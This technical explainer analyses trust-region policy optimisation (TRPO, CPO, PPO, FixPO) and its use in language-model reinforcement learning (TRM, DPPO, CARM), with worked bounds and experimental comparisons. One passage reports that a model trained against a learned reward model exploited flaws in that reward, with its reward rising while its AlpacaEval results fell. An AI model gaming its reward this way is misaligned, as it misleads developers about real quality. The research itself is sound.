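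The experiments set δ to 0.01 nats. An update that uses the whole cap is almost 800 times too large for the theoretical penalty to certify an improvement. Pinsker's inequality still limits the average TV to 0.071 per update, but it gives no useful limit over a whole training run. Training the simulated robots took 200 updates, so even in a state where every update stayed within 0.01 nats, the TV limits add up to 14, and TV can never exceed 1.

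### A TRPO update, step by step

1. Run the current policy and record the states, actions and rewards. Schulman and colleagues used 50,000 simulated steps per update for a swimming robot and a million for hopping and walking ones. The discounted sum of the rewards that follow an action is an estimate of its value.
2. Build the surrogate by averaging each action's estimated value times its probability ratio. Compute the slope g of this average with respect to the policy's parameters.
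3. Approximate the average KL for a small parameter change x by ½xᵀFx, where F is the Fisher information matrix. There is no linear term because the KL is at its minimum, zero, when nothing changes. The approximation is the same for both directions of KL.
4. Find the direction s that solves Fs = g. This direction gives the largest predicted gain for a given KL. For the networks that Schulman and colleagues trained on Atari games, F would have had over a billion entries, so TRPO never writes it out. It uses the conjugate gradient method, which needs only the products of F with a series of vectors. Ten rounds were enough, and by computing the products on a tenth of the data they kept the total cost close to that of computing g.
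5. Multiply s by √(2δ/sᵀFs), which makes the approximate KL equal to δ.
6. Check the step against the real surrogate and the real average KL on the sampled states. If the surrogate hasn't improved or the KL exceeds δ, shrink the step and try again. Without this line search, TRPO occasionally took a large step that ruined the policy.

The Fisher matrix matters because some parameters affect the policy much more than others. Suppose a robot draws the movements of two joints from normal distributions with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, and the surrogate has the same slope for both means. The KL divergence is the squared shift in a mean divided by twice the variance, so a given shift produces 100 times as much KL at the first joint. With a KL limit of δ = 0.01, TRPO moves the second mean by 0.141 and the first by only 0.0014. An ordinary gradient step with the same KL would move both by 0.014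 and achieve about a fifth of the predicted gain.

Schulman and colleagues tested TRPO with two ways of collecting data. One runs the policy from start to finish. The other, called vine, resets the simulator to chosen states and tries several actions from each. Vine gives less noisy estimates, but such resets are rarely possible outside a simulator. TRPO learned to swim, hop and walk with both methods. The natural policy gradient, an older method that uses the same search direction but a fixed penalty coefficient, never learned to hop or walk forwards, even with the best of several step sizes.

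"Trust Region Policy Optimization" could test a cap on the worst state's KL divergence only on a much easier task, balancing a pole on a cart with a six-parameter policy. Learning was somewhat slower than with a cap on the average KL divergence but otherwise similar. This is weak evidence that the average is an adequate replacement in larger problems.

The better version of TRPO beat deep Q-learning, which learns the value of each action, on four of seven Atari games. It lost on all seven to a method that learned from tree search. Each TRPO score came from a single run, and Schulman and colleagues warn that scores varied substantially between runs.

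### CPO and the size of its guarantee

Achiam and colleagues designed CPO for tasks that have safety costs as well as rewards. A robot might earn a reward for running fast and incur a cost of 1 for every step in an unsafe area, with a limit on its total discounted cost. CPO predicts the new policy's reward and cost in the same way, from old data. It then searches for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those within both the KL cap and the cost limit. If an earlier update overshot and no such policy exists, CPO takes a step purely to reduce the cost.

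Achiam and colleagues also prove a guarantee for any update with a cap on the average KL, including TRPO's. The learner can always keep the old policy, whose predicted gain is zero, so the policy it chooses has a predicted gain of at least zero. Combining their bound on the surrogate's error with Pinsker's inequality then gives, with ε′ again the largest absolute value of the new policy's average advantage in any state,

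J(new) ≥ J(old) − √(2δ) γε′ / (1 − γ)².

For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the guarantee therefore limits an update's loss to about 1,400ε′. The performance difference identity gives a limit of 100ε′ without using the cap δ, because the new policy's average advantage is at least −ε′ in every state and the discounted weights add up to 100. The guarantee is fourteen times weaker than this limit and improves on it only when δ is below (1−γ)²/(2γ²), or about 0.00005 nats.

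The guarantee for costs has the same form. At γ = 0.995, the value Achiam and colleagues used in their experiments, it allows a cost to exceed its limit by about 5,600 times the cost version of ε′. In one set of tasks, robots earned rewards for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower strip. The cost limit was 5 or 10. If the cost version of ε′ were 0.04, the guarantee would allow an overshoot of 225, although the total discounted cost could never exceed 200.

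CPO did far better in practice, keeping costs close to the limit in every task, while TRPO, which ignored costs, exceeded it. Fixed penalties for unsafe steps were hard to set. With a four-legged robot on the circle task, a penalty of 1 led to enormous costs, and a penalty of 5 stopped the robot from earning any reward. In most tasks, CPO also added the predicted probability of entering the unsafe area soon to the cost. This safety margin accounted for part of its success, but CPO still nearly met the limit without it. These results are good evidence for the algorithm, but at these settings the Pinsker-based guarantee can't explain them.

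### PPO's clipped ratio

TRPO's constrained updates are expensive and hard to run on small batches of data. In 2017, a team led by John Schulman proposed PPO, which replaces the KL cap with a change to the objective and needs only ordinary gradient steps. For a sampled action with probability ratio r and estimated advantage A, the objective is

min( r × A, clip(r) × A ),

where clip(r) moves r to the nearest value between 1 − c and 1 + c. Suppose c is 0.2. If the advantage is positive, making the action more likely improves the objective until r reaches 1.2, after which there is nothing more to gain. If the advantage is negative, making the action less likely helps until r falls to 0.8. The minimum ensures that mistakes still count in full. If an action with a negative advantage has become more likely, with r at 1.5, the objective still rewards bringing it back down.

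Lascu, Šiška and Szpruch (2025), in *PPO in the Fisher-Rao Geometry*, explain the clipping as an attempt to limit TV. In any state, provided the old policy gives every action some probability,

TV = ½ × the average of |r − 1| over the old policy's actions.

The delivery robot's ratios r are 0.625 for going forward, 2 for turning and 4 for stopping. The average of |r − 1| under its reference policy is 0.60, and half of that is the total variation distance, 0.30.

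If every ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, TV would be at most 0.1 and KL(old‖new) at most 0.0204 nats. Rare actions would be limited even more tightly, because an action with a probability of one in a million could rise only to 1.2 in a million in one update.

But clipping doesn't keep the ratios in this range. Once a ratio passes the boundary in the direction the advantage favours, that sample's term in the objective is flat, so its gradient is zero. One gradient step can take a ratio from 1.19 to 1.5, and the clipped term won't bring it back. Gradient steps for other samples can push it further, since a neural network uses the same parameters in every state. Actions that the old policy didn't take in the batch have no term in the objective, so clipping never applies to them.

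### Measuring the updates

In *Policy Search by Target Distribution Learning for Continuous Control*, Zhang, Li and Li (2020) took a separate sample of 2,048 steps at each update and recorded the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any sampled state. With TRPO's cap set at 0.01 nats, the largest divergence reached about 1 nat, roughly 100 times the cap.

TRPO caps the average KL across states, so this measurement does not by itself show a failure to enforce the limit, although Zhang and colleagues present it that way. If one state in a hundred changes by 1 nat and the others don't change, the average is 0.01 nats. The measurement does show that capping the average does little to limit the change in any particular state. At 1 nat, TV can be as high as 0.66, so a policy can change most of its behaviour in a few states without exceeding the cap.

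PPO fails to limit the size of its updates, whether measured by KL divergence or by the probability ratios it is meant to control. *Mirror Learning* (Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster, 2022) cites two 2020 studies as evidence, one led by Logan Engstrom and the other by Yuhui Wang.

Zhang and colleagues found that PPO can become unstable even on a trivial problem. The policy chooses a number a and receives a penalty of a², so the best policy always chooses 0. PPO's choices oscillated and then diverged. As the policy grows more certain, the standard deviation σ of its choices shrinks, and the gradient grows in proportion to 1/σ. If σ falls to a tenth of its value, an ordinary gradient step becomes ten times as long, and a step of any given length produces 100 times as much KL, so the KL per update grows 10,000-fold. A narrower clipping range delayed the instability but didn't prevent it.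 TRPO doesn't have this problem, because its line search would reject such a step.

PPO usually makes several passes over each batch, and with every pass more samples reach the flat part of the objective, where the policy can drift. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of passes on a hopping task, PPO learned faster at first but ended up with a worse policy.

### Explaining PPO without a trust region

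If PPO regularly leaves its trust region, the trust-region bounds can't explain why it works so well. Kuba and colleagues offer another explanation, a framework they call mirror learning. Each update maximises the average advantage minus a penalty, called the drift, within some neighbourhood of the old policy. The drift must never be negative, and at the old policy both its value and its slope must be zero. Kuba and colleagues prove that under these conditions the return never falls between updates and converges to the best possible return.

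TRPO fits the framework with zero drift and a KL ball as the neighbourhood. PPO fits with no restriction on the neighbourhood, because its clipped objective equals the ordinary surrogate minus a penalty that is zero until a ratio leaves the clipping range.

A policy that maximizes TRPO's surrogate within the KL limit has a return at least as high as the old policy's, however large the step. If its average advantage were negative in some state, switching back to the old policy in that state alone would raise the surrogate without increasing the KL, so the policy wouldn't be the maximizer. Its average advantage is therefore at least zero in every state, and by the performance difference identity its return can't be lower than the old policy's, whichever states it visits.

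This argument assumes that the learner knows the exact advantages, gives some weight to every state, and can change its behaviour in one state without affecting the others. The two-junction robot from the discussion of the surrogate fails the last two conditions. Its old policy always went forward, so the data included no visits to the second junction after a turn. Even with such visits, it couldn't have learned to go forward after a turn, because it used a single turning probability for both junctions. Neural networks also share parameters across states, which is a major reason to use a trust region.

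Mirror learning also places no general limit on how far a policy moves. Its theorem still holds with zero drift and no neighbourhood constraint, when the update switches to the action that looks best in each state. Kuba and colleagues tested several kinds of drift on three toy problems, the largest a five-by-five grid, with one run of each algorithm. The returns rose steadily, as the theorem predicts, but these problems are small enough to meet its assumptions.

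Lascu and colleagues try to put PPO on firmer ground by changing the penalty. They start from a new improvement bound,

J(new) ≥ surrogate − 8R/(1 − γ)³ × (the average of TV² over the old policy's states),

where R is the size of the largest reward. This would combine the advantages of the earlier bounds, since the penalty is quadratic in TV like Schulman and colleagues' and uses an average over states like Achiam and colleagues'. To avoid the kink in TV, they replace TV² with a smooth upper bound based on the Fisher-Rao distance, another measure of the difference between distributions. If there are finitely many actions, and the fixed measure in its definition weights them equally, this upper bound is proportional to the sum of the squared changes in their probabilities. They call the resulting algorithm FR-PPO and prove that it improves steadily and converges.

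However, an example contradicts the bound. Let γ be 0.5, and suppose a robot starts at a junction where its old policy turns into a side corridor once in a billion trips and almost always does something harmless there. The new policy turns once in a thousand trips and, in the corridor, always takes an action that costs 1 and ends the trip. The true loss is 0.001 × 0.5, or 0.0005, but the bound limits it to about 0.00003. The large change in the corridor adds little to the average of TV², because the old policy almost never went there.

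FR-PPO's steady improvement doesn't depend on this bound. The exact algorithm solves a separate problem in each state, so its average advantage is never negative, and the argument from mirror learning applies. Any result that relies on the bound, which may include the convergence rate, needs another proof. Unlike KL(new‖old), the new penalty also gives rare behaviours no extra protection. A rise in probability from one in a million to 1% incurs about the same penalty as a rise from 50% to 51%.

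### Repairing the constraint

*Guaranteed Trust Region Optimization via Two-Phase KL Penalization* (Zentner, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents FixPO, an algorithm that enforces the KL limit in every sampled state. Each update starts with ordinary gradient steps on the surrogate minus a KL penalty. FixPO adjusts the penalty coefficient after every step, aiming to keep the largest KL in any sampled state at about a third of the limit. It then runs a "fixup" phase, which checks every state in the data. If any state exceeds the limit, FixPO takes gradient steps that reduce the KL and checks all the states again, repeating this until every state is within the limit.

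On a walking task, the fixup phase added only 5 to 10 gradient steps to the 160 in the main phase. Zentner and colleagues can't prove that the fixup phase always finishes, but a policy that passes always exists, since the old policy has a KL of zero from itself.

An early version of PPO also used an adjustable KL penalty and did poorly. Kuba and colleagues blame the sudden jumps in its coefficient, which violate the continuity their theory requires. FixPO adjusts its penalty more gradually, which seems to work much better. On six simulated control tasks, it generally matched or beat TRPO and PPO.

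When Zentner and colleagues removed the fixup phase, rewards rose on most tasks, but some runs went badly because the policy left the trust region. So strictly enforcing the trust region seems to lower average reward a little and make training more reliable.

FixPO still enforces only a loose limit. Performance was about the same for limits between 0.1 and 0.5 nats per state. At 0.5 nats, Pinsker's inequality allows the probability of an action to change by up to 50 percentage points in a single update. FixPO also checks only the states in its data, so a new policy can exceed the limit in states that the old one didn't reach.

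## Trust regions for long language-model outputs

A language model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before a program checks its final answer and assigns a reward. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward 4,096 tokens away would count for practically nothing, so developers usually train language models without discounting, which means setting γ to 1. The improvement bounds behind TRPO and CPO can't be used in that case because they divide by (1 − γ)², which is zero. Bounds for language models use T, the maximum number of tokens in a response, in place of 1/(1 − γ).

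The surrogate objective also becomes less accurate as responses get longer. The probability of a response changes by the product of its tokens' probability ratios, but the surrogate only adds up each ratio's difference from 1. If a new policy makes each of 4,096 tokens 0.1% more likely, the whole response becomes about 60 times as likely, while the surrogate estimates about 5 times.

### Why identical weights give different probabilities

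The rollout policy differs from the policy being trained because of software, expert routing and outdated copies of the model. Li and colleagues trace the part caused by software to rounding. Computers add long lists of numbers in parallel and round each partial sum, so the result depends on the order of addition. Inference software may also store intermediate results in 8 bits to save memory, while training software uses 16 or 32. The effect on one token is usually negligible, but it builds up over a long response.

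With expert routing, a tiny rounding error can change which sub-network the model uses when two have almost equal scores. Rollout router replay prevents this by recording which sub-networks the inference software used and making the training software use the same ones.

Outdated data would cause a mismatch even with perfect software. Developers usually split each batch of responses across several updates, and the policy has already moved by the second update. Qi, Zhou and colleagues split the responses to 256 prompts across eight updates in some of the larger experiments in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2026).

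Qi and colleagues also compared inference and training software running the same mixture-of-experts model with identical weights. The probability ratio fluctuated widely for rare tokens, but the TV at each token was much more stable.

### Error bounds at 4,096 tokens

Li and colleagues set out to bound the surrogate's error, which is the difference between the true change in average reward and the change it predicts. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest KL(rollout‖new) at any token in any context, and ε the largest TV. The classical bound is

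error ≤ 2T(T − 1)ε² ≤ T(T − 1)δ,

where the second step is Pinsker's inequality. For 4,096 tokens and a δ of 10⁻⁴ nats, it limits the error to 1,677, although the reward can't change by more than 1.

Three of the tighter bounds break the error down in the same way as the classical bound. At each position, the new policy's average advantage is at most 2ε in size, and it faces different contexts from those in the data. The total error is therefore at most 4ε times the sum of the context drifts, where the drift at position t is the TV between the two policies' distributions over the text so far. These bounds differ mainly in how they limit this drift:

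- The coupling bound adds up the TVs of the earlier tokens, giving (t − 1)ε, and caps the result at 1. The classical bound leaves out the cap.
- The Pinsker-Marginal bound adds up the KLs of the earlier tokens and applies Pinsker's inequality once, giving √((t − 1)δ/2).
- The mixed bound uses the divergence over the whole response as the limit at every position.

A fourth bound, the adaptive bound, multiplies the average TV at each position by a limit on the TV between the two policies' distributions over the rest of the response. This limit is 1 or the coupling or Pinsker limit for the remaining tokens, whichever is smallest. The error is at most four times the sum of these products. The adaptive bound is never looser than the coupling and Pinsker-Marginal bounds, but its value depends on the data.

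The table gives the values that Li and colleagues calculate for a δ of 10⁻⁴ nats and a sequence-level KL of 0.01 nats. The third column also assumes measured TVs of 0.005 per token and 0.05 per response, which are below the upper bounds from Pinsker's inequality. The last column, which is not in their paper, shows how small δ must be for the value in the second column to fall to 1.

| Bound | Error limit from KL alone | Error limit from KL and TV | Token KL at which the KL-only limit is 1 |
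|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 1,677 | 839 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Coupling | 113.8 | 79.9 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Pinsker-Marginal | 35.0 | 24.7 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Mixed | 8.2 | 4.1 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

Li and colleagues claim the first "non-vacuous" improvement guarantee for long responses, but even their best values, 8.2 and 4.1, exceed the largest possible reward. The mixed bound also assumes a sequence-level KL only about a fortieth of what 4,096 tokens at 10⁻⁴ nats each would allow. If only the token limit is known, the best value is 35.0.

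For the mixed bound, the last column assumes that the sequence-level KL shrinks in proportion to δ. If the TVs shrink with the square root of δ, the limit of 4.1 falls to 1 at 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ nats. Li and colleagues allow the average reward to change by twice the TV, but when rewards lie between 0 and 1 it can change by at most the TV. They could therefore have halved every error limit in the table, though the lowest would still be about 2.

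Even a limit below 1 can be too loose to be useful. The average reward can't rise by more than the sequence-level TV, which is 0.05 in the example. The mixed TV bound is 4Tε times this maximum gain, or 82 times in the example. It is smaller than the maximum gain only if ε is below 1/(4T), or 0.00006. Ensuring this through Pinsker's inequality requires a token KL below about 7 × 10⁻⁹ nats.

### Dropping whole responses

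Li and colleagues propose Trust Region Masking (TRM), which computes KL(rollout‖new) at every token of each sampled response. If the KL exceeds the threshold at any token, TRM drops the whole response from the update. They reason that the surrogate's error accumulates along the response, so one badly mismatched token makes the whole response unreliable as evidence about the new policy.

Li and colleagues' guarantee for TRM assumes that the token KL stays within the threshold in every context the policy could reach, including contexts absent from the data. They acknowledge that TRM has nothing to drop if this assumption holds, and that the error bound no longer applies if it fails. So the mask doesn't produce the guarantee, but it can show that the assumption is false. They recommend keeping the acceptance rate above 70%, although a single rejected response is enough to refute the assumption.

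The paper also derives a guarantee that doesn't need the assumption. It subtracts an error term, the rejection rate and the sequence-level TV from the gain predicted from the accepted responses. Since the true gain can't exceed the sequence-level TV, this guarantee can certify an improvement only when the predicted gain is larger than any gain the policy could make.

Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths problems and tested it on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. They used GRPO, a version of PPO that compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. To reproduce a realistic mismatch, they generated text with one program and computed updates with another. They tracked the gap between the average log-probabilities the two programs assigned to each response.

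Ordinary PPO clipping led to a larger gap and a lower test score than weighting tokens by their ratios without clipping. With a threshold of 0.05 nats, TRM kept the gap bounded and the score rising. A variant that limited the average token KL to 0.001 nats also trained stably. Looser limits of 0.1 on the maximum and 0.002 on the average each failed alone but worked together.

These results cover one model and one test, and they support the filter more than the theory. The threshold of 0.05 nats is about 2,000 times the largest value at which any of the bounds above falls to 1. If we know only that the divergence is within this threshold, the Pinsker-Marginal bound is about 2,600.

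TRM is also biased against long responses. If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, TRM accepts 66% of responses with 4,096 tokens but only 19% of those with 16,384. This could be harmful when hard problems need long solutions. Li and colleagues suggest variants that average the size of the ratio changes over the response, so that length matters much less.

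### Ratios and probabilities

Qi and colleagues still mask individual tokens but measure distance differently. PPO's clipping depends on the sampled token's probability ratio, which can be a poor guide to how much probability has moved. They illustrate this with two tokens, shown here with the KL of each probability change, computed by merging all other tokens into one outcome.

| | Rare token | Common token |
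|---|---|---|
| Probability under the rollout policy | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| Probability under the new policy | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Probability ratio | 100 | 0.81 |
| Change in probability | 0.0099 | 0.19 |
| Two-outcome KL(rollout‖new), nats | 0.0095 | 0.181 |
| Clipping to 0.8–1.2 | Blocks further increases | Allows further decreases |

Clipping in effect estimates the TV from one sampled token, as half of |r − 1|, where r is the token's probability ratio. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* identifies this single-token estimate as a source of noise. For the rare token, the estimate is 49.5, though TV can't exceed 1. For the common token, it is 0.096, about half the drop in that token's probability.

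The clipped tokens are often useful. In one of Qi and colleagues' training runs, these tokens included many numbers and mathematical symbols, along with words such as "Wait", "Since" and "Thus" that mark steps in an argument. When the researchers stopped clipping tokens with a rollout probability below 0.1, a small Qwen3 model learned substantially faster. Relaxing both the upper and lower clipping limits worked best. Relaxing only the lower limit gave the fastest start, but performance later fell as the model's outputs became less varied.

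### The DPPO mask

Divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), the algorithm that Qi and colleagues propose, drops a token's term from the update when two conditions hold:

1. The update would push the token's ratio further from 1. This happens when the advantage is positive and the ratio is already above 1, or when the advantage is negative and the ratio is already below 1.
2. The divergence between the two next-token distributions exceeds a threshold.

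DPPO always keeps updates that bring the ratio back towards 1. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) points out that DPPO changes only PPO's test of distance and keeps its test of direction, which depends only on the sampled token.

Measuring the full divergence requires the probability of every possible token at every position. Li and colleagues say this requires no extra computation during inference, because the software computes those probabilities anyway. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, storing them for a 4,096-token response takes about 0.8 gigabytes of memory, and a batch can contain thousands of responses.

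DPPO therefore uses two estimates. The binary estimate merges all tokens except the sampled one, so its TV is the change in the sampled token's probability. The top-K estimate keeps the 20 most likely tokens and the sampled one, and merges the rest. Merging outcomes cannot increase a divergence, as in the proof of Pinsker's inequality, so both estimates are lower bounds on the true value.

The binary estimate can miss a large change. If the sampled token's probability stays at 0.10 while another's falls from 0.80 to 0.40, the estimate is zero but the TV is at least 0.40. The top-K estimate misses much less. In one run, the 20 most likely tokens held 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 training steps. Even so, the two estimates gave similar results in training, so Qi and colleagues mostly used the simpler one.

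In their stability tests, they set the threshold to 0.15 for TV or 0.05 nats for KL. Either threshold would allow the change to the rare token in the table and block further decreases for the common token. But most of the larger runs used a TV threshold of 0.2, which would also allow the common token's fall from 0.99 to 0.80.

*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) describes PPO as placing a relative limit on a token's probability and DPPO as placing an absolute one. The absolute limit lets the probabilities of rare tokens rise much further. A token with a probability of one in a million reaches PPO's clipping limit at 1.2 in a million, while DPPO starts to block increases only at about 15% with the TV threshold, or 4.9% with the KL threshold. This helps a model learn unusual steps in a proof, but DPPO's mask does little to hold down tokens that developers want to keep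 rare.

### Which updates make training collapse

To test stability, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve some of the time. With a stable algorithm, the model should eventually solve nearly all of them. In each round, the model wrote 8 responses to each of 64 problems, and the algorithm used those responses to update the model four times.

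DPPO came close to a perfect score and kept the mismatch between rollout and training probabilities low. Methods without a trust region did well at first, but the mismatch grew until performance collapsed, even though the learning rate was very small.

The choice of reference policy also mattered. Many open-source systems recompute the old policy's probabilities with the training software and measure distance from those, which ignores the mismatch between that software and the software that generates the outputs. A clipping method that used this reference collapsed, and so did DPPO when Qi and colleagues switched it to the same reference. Measuring distance from the rollout policy also avoids recomputing the probabilities, which they estimate takes up about 25% of training.

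They then looked for the updates responsible. They took an unstable algorithm with no mask and blocked an update only if it would further reduce the probability of a token in a poorly rewarded response and that probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. This stabilised training, though at most 0.5% of updates met the condition. Training remained unstable when they raised the cutoff to 0.8, or kept it at 0.5 but measured the fall from the recomputed probabilities.

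Blocking these updates prevented the collapse, which is stronger evidence that they caused it than a correlation would be. Qi and colleagues suggest that heavily penalising a token the model considers likely can damage what it has learned. But they tested only one small model, and they concentrated on poorly rewarded responses because they expected the others to be safe.

The larger runs used Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, about 13,000 maths problems and responses of up to 16,384 tokens. DPPO trained more stably and reached better final results than GRPO in all five configurations. On the 30-billion-parameter base model, DPPO without router replay beat the other methods with router replay.

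Qi and colleagues also trained models to maximise the score of a learned reward model. After 150 steps, DPPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 80.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended answers, compared with 77.1% for GRPO and 59.4% for the original model. With further training, DPPO's reward kept rising while its AlpacaEval results got worse, so the model was exploiting flaws in the reward. A trust region around the rollout policy can't prevent this, because the region moves with the policy.

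### Whether the two accounts conflict

Li and colleagues argue that masking tokens can't restore the improvement guarantee, because deleting terms from an update doesn't change the distance between the two policies. This is correct, but the same reasoning applies to masking whole responses. Both kinds of mask can only influence where the policy moves next.

They also call control of the average divergence "provably insufficient". Their proof uses a single context that the rollout policy reaches with a tiny probability p. The token KL is 1 nat there and zero everywhere else, so the maximum is 1 while the average is close to zero. This shows that an average can't bound the maximum, but it doesn't show that an average can't bound the surrogate's error. The error here is tiny because the policies almost never reach the context where they differ.

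Qi and colleagues do prove a bound based on averages. Let S be the expected sum of the token TVs over a response, and let ξ be the largest size of the reward. Then

true gain ≥ predicted gain − 4ξS.

The two theories are compatible. Setting the limit on the rest of the response to its cap of 1 turns Li and colleagues' adaptive bound into exactly this bound, which has no maximum over tokens.

However, the average bound can never guarantee an improvement. The surrogate's predicted gain is the average of the reward times the sum of (r − 1) over the tokens. Since the average of |r − 1| is twice the TV, this gain is at most 2ξS, which is half the penalty. The bound can still limit losses, but no better than the coupling argument, which directly bounds the loss by 2ξS.

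So neither theory explains why training is stable at the thresholds the two teams used. The experiments don't settle the dispute, because Li and colleagues tested TRM against ratio clipping, and Qi and colleagues didn't test DPPO against TRM.

The masks treat some responses differently. Suppose a token has probability 0.001 under the rollout policy and 0.9 under the policy in training, perhaps because of a routing error, and the response earns a low reward. The ratio is 900. (Li and colleagues give the probabilities in the opposite order, which would make the ratio about 0.001.) PPO and DPPO both keep the token's term because reducing its probability moves the ratio back towards 1. A numerical error therefore gets 900 times the normal weight. TRM drops the whole response.

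Qi and colleagues limit this problem in their larger runs by capping the ratio at 5. Yet in their stability tests, a cap of 3 made training collapse sooner, perhaps because it reduced the weight of useful rare tokens. TRM avoids the extreme weight without a cap, but the model then learns nothing from the rest of the response.

### Later methods and an outside test

A deviation early in a response affects more of the later text than one near the end. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets tighter divergence limits for early tokens. It also limits the average divergence over the text so far, so a response that has already diverged can diverge less from then on. The classical error bound contains the square of the token threshold. The paper's bound replaces one of those two factors with this smaller average, but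 it still grows with the square of the response length, T².

Mao and colleagues report the best average scores for their method on recent AIME competitions across several model sizes, including in comparisons with DPPO. Their paper shares an author with the DPPO paper, so it isn't an independent replication.

*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* adjusts the clipping range according to how rare a correct answer is. Under a limit on KL(new‖old), the best policy raises a response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its advantage, as in the Gibbs principle. If one of eight attempts is correct, it has an advantage of 7/8; if seven are correct, each has an advantage of 1/8. The method therefore allows ratios up to 1.005 for a single correct answer, but only up to 1.003 when all eight are correct.

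These ratios are geometric means over the tokens of a response, so a ratio close to 1 can still mean a large change in the probability of the whole response. With a geometric mean of 1.005 over 1,000 tokens, the whole response becomes about 147 times as likely.

On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, adaptive clipping scored 17.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 16.2% for fixed limits of the same maximum width. Across six maths tests, the average rose only from 37.7% to 37.9%, and one score fell. Most of the other results come from single runs, and the experiments don't include DPPO or TRM.

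Large changes can also cancel out in a geometric mean. If one token becomes ten times as likely and another a tenth as likely, the geometric mean of their ratios is 1. *CARM* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead averages the absolute values of the log-ratios and drops responses whose average is too high. In a batch of 1,024 responses, this rule rejected 195 that the geometric-mean rule had accepted, although the two rules used different thresholds.

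They also ran an outside test of TRM, training Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters using three random seeds. The table shows average scores on four maths tests and four coding tests. IcePop masks individual tokens, and the last three methods mask whole responses.

| Method | Maths, 4B model | Maths, 9B model | Coding, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra mask | 43.7% | 64.1% | 58.4% |
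| IcePop | 36.9% | 57.9% | 65.4% |
| TRM | 54.8% | 66.9% | 61.5% |
| Geometric mean | 61.6% | 67.3% | 65.3% |
| CARM | 63.5% | 70.4% | 68.3% |

TRM improved on ordinary GRPO in all three comparisons, which supports Li and colleagues' claim that dropping mismatched responses helps. But both masks based on averages did better than TRM, even though TRM rejected more responses than CARM. Zhang and colleagues designed the winning method themselves and didn't test DPPO, and the results for IcePop show that the ranking can depend on the task.

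Averages can also fail if the threshold is badly chosen. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) describes earlier runs that required the geometric mean to stay between 0.999 and 1.001. This rejected up to 99% of the data, and training collapsed. The replacement method estimates the KL at each token from the sampled token's probability, much as DPPO does, but averages the estimates over the response and then accepts or rejects the whole response, as TRM does.

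## Keeping a language model near a fixed reference model

Trust regions don't limit how far a policy can move over all of training, so developers also measure the KL divergence from a fixed reference model, usually the language model before reinforcement learning. They can then apply Pinsker's inequality directly to the finished model and the reference, instead of adding up the bounds for hundreds of updates.

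However, the total KL is rarely small enough for the inequality to be useful. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 1,000-token response, and the inequality is vacuous at 2 nats or more. Developers therefore use this KL mostly as a penalty during training and as a measure of how far the model has moved.

### The penalised objective

For each prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximises

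E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where r is the reward for a response, π_ref is the reference model and β is the price of each nat in units of reward. By the Gibbs principle, the best policy is the reference tilted by e^(r/β),

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities of all responses y sum to one.

A KL budget leads to the same solutions as a KL penalty, as in robust control. Mroueh notes that for a budget of Δ nats averaged over prompts, β takes the value that makes the average KL exactly Δ. When rewards under the reference are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, tilting raises the average reward by σ²/β at a KL of σ²/(2β²). A budget of Δ then corresponds to β = σ/√(2Δ), which is 0.5 when Δ is 2 nats and σ is 1.

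For other rewards, a small change in β can increase the KL far more. Suppose a response with a reference probability of one in a million has a reward of 1 and all others have a reward of 0. Tilting multiplies the odds of that response by e^(1/β). The best policy produces it 2.2% of the time at β = 0.1, with a KL of 0.19 nats, and 99.8% of the time at β = 0.05, with a KL of 13.8 nats. A developer who has chosen β still has to measure the KL to know how far the model will move from the reference.

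If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality does give a limit that depends on β alone. The gain in average reward is at most the TV between the best policy and the reference. By the identity that Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived, the gain also equals β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, each of which is at least 2 TV². So 4β TV² ≤ TV, and therefore

TV ≤ 1/(4β).

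At β = 1, the best policy stays within a TV of 0.25 from the reference, but at β = 0.25 the limit is already 1, the largest possible TV. Researchers often use much smaller values of β. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) uses values from 0.005 to 1, and *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) uses 0.001 in one of its main comparisons.

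### Estimating the KL from samples

Nobody can sum over every possible response, so training software estimates the KL from the tokens that the policy happens to produce. Let w be the reference's probability of a sampled token divided by the current policy's. Three estimates are common:

- K1 = −log w
- K2 = ½ (log w)²
- K3 = w − 1 − log w

The table applies them to the delivery robot, whose true KL(new‖reference) is 0.250 nats. The last two columns describe estimates from a single action sampled from the new policy.

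| Estimate | Go forward | Turn | Stop | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | −0.470 | 0.693 | 1.386 | 0.250 | 0.76 |
| K2 | 0.110 | 0.240 | 0.961 | 0.319 | 0.33 |
| K3 | 0.130 | 0.193 | 0.636 | 0.250 | 0.19 |

K1 is the definition of KL applied to one sample. It is right on average but noisy, and it can be negative even though a KL divergence can't. K3 adds w − 1, which averages zero over the policy's own samples, so the estimate stays unbiased. For the robot, the added term cancels most of the noise, so K1 would need about 15 times as many samples as K3 for the same precision.

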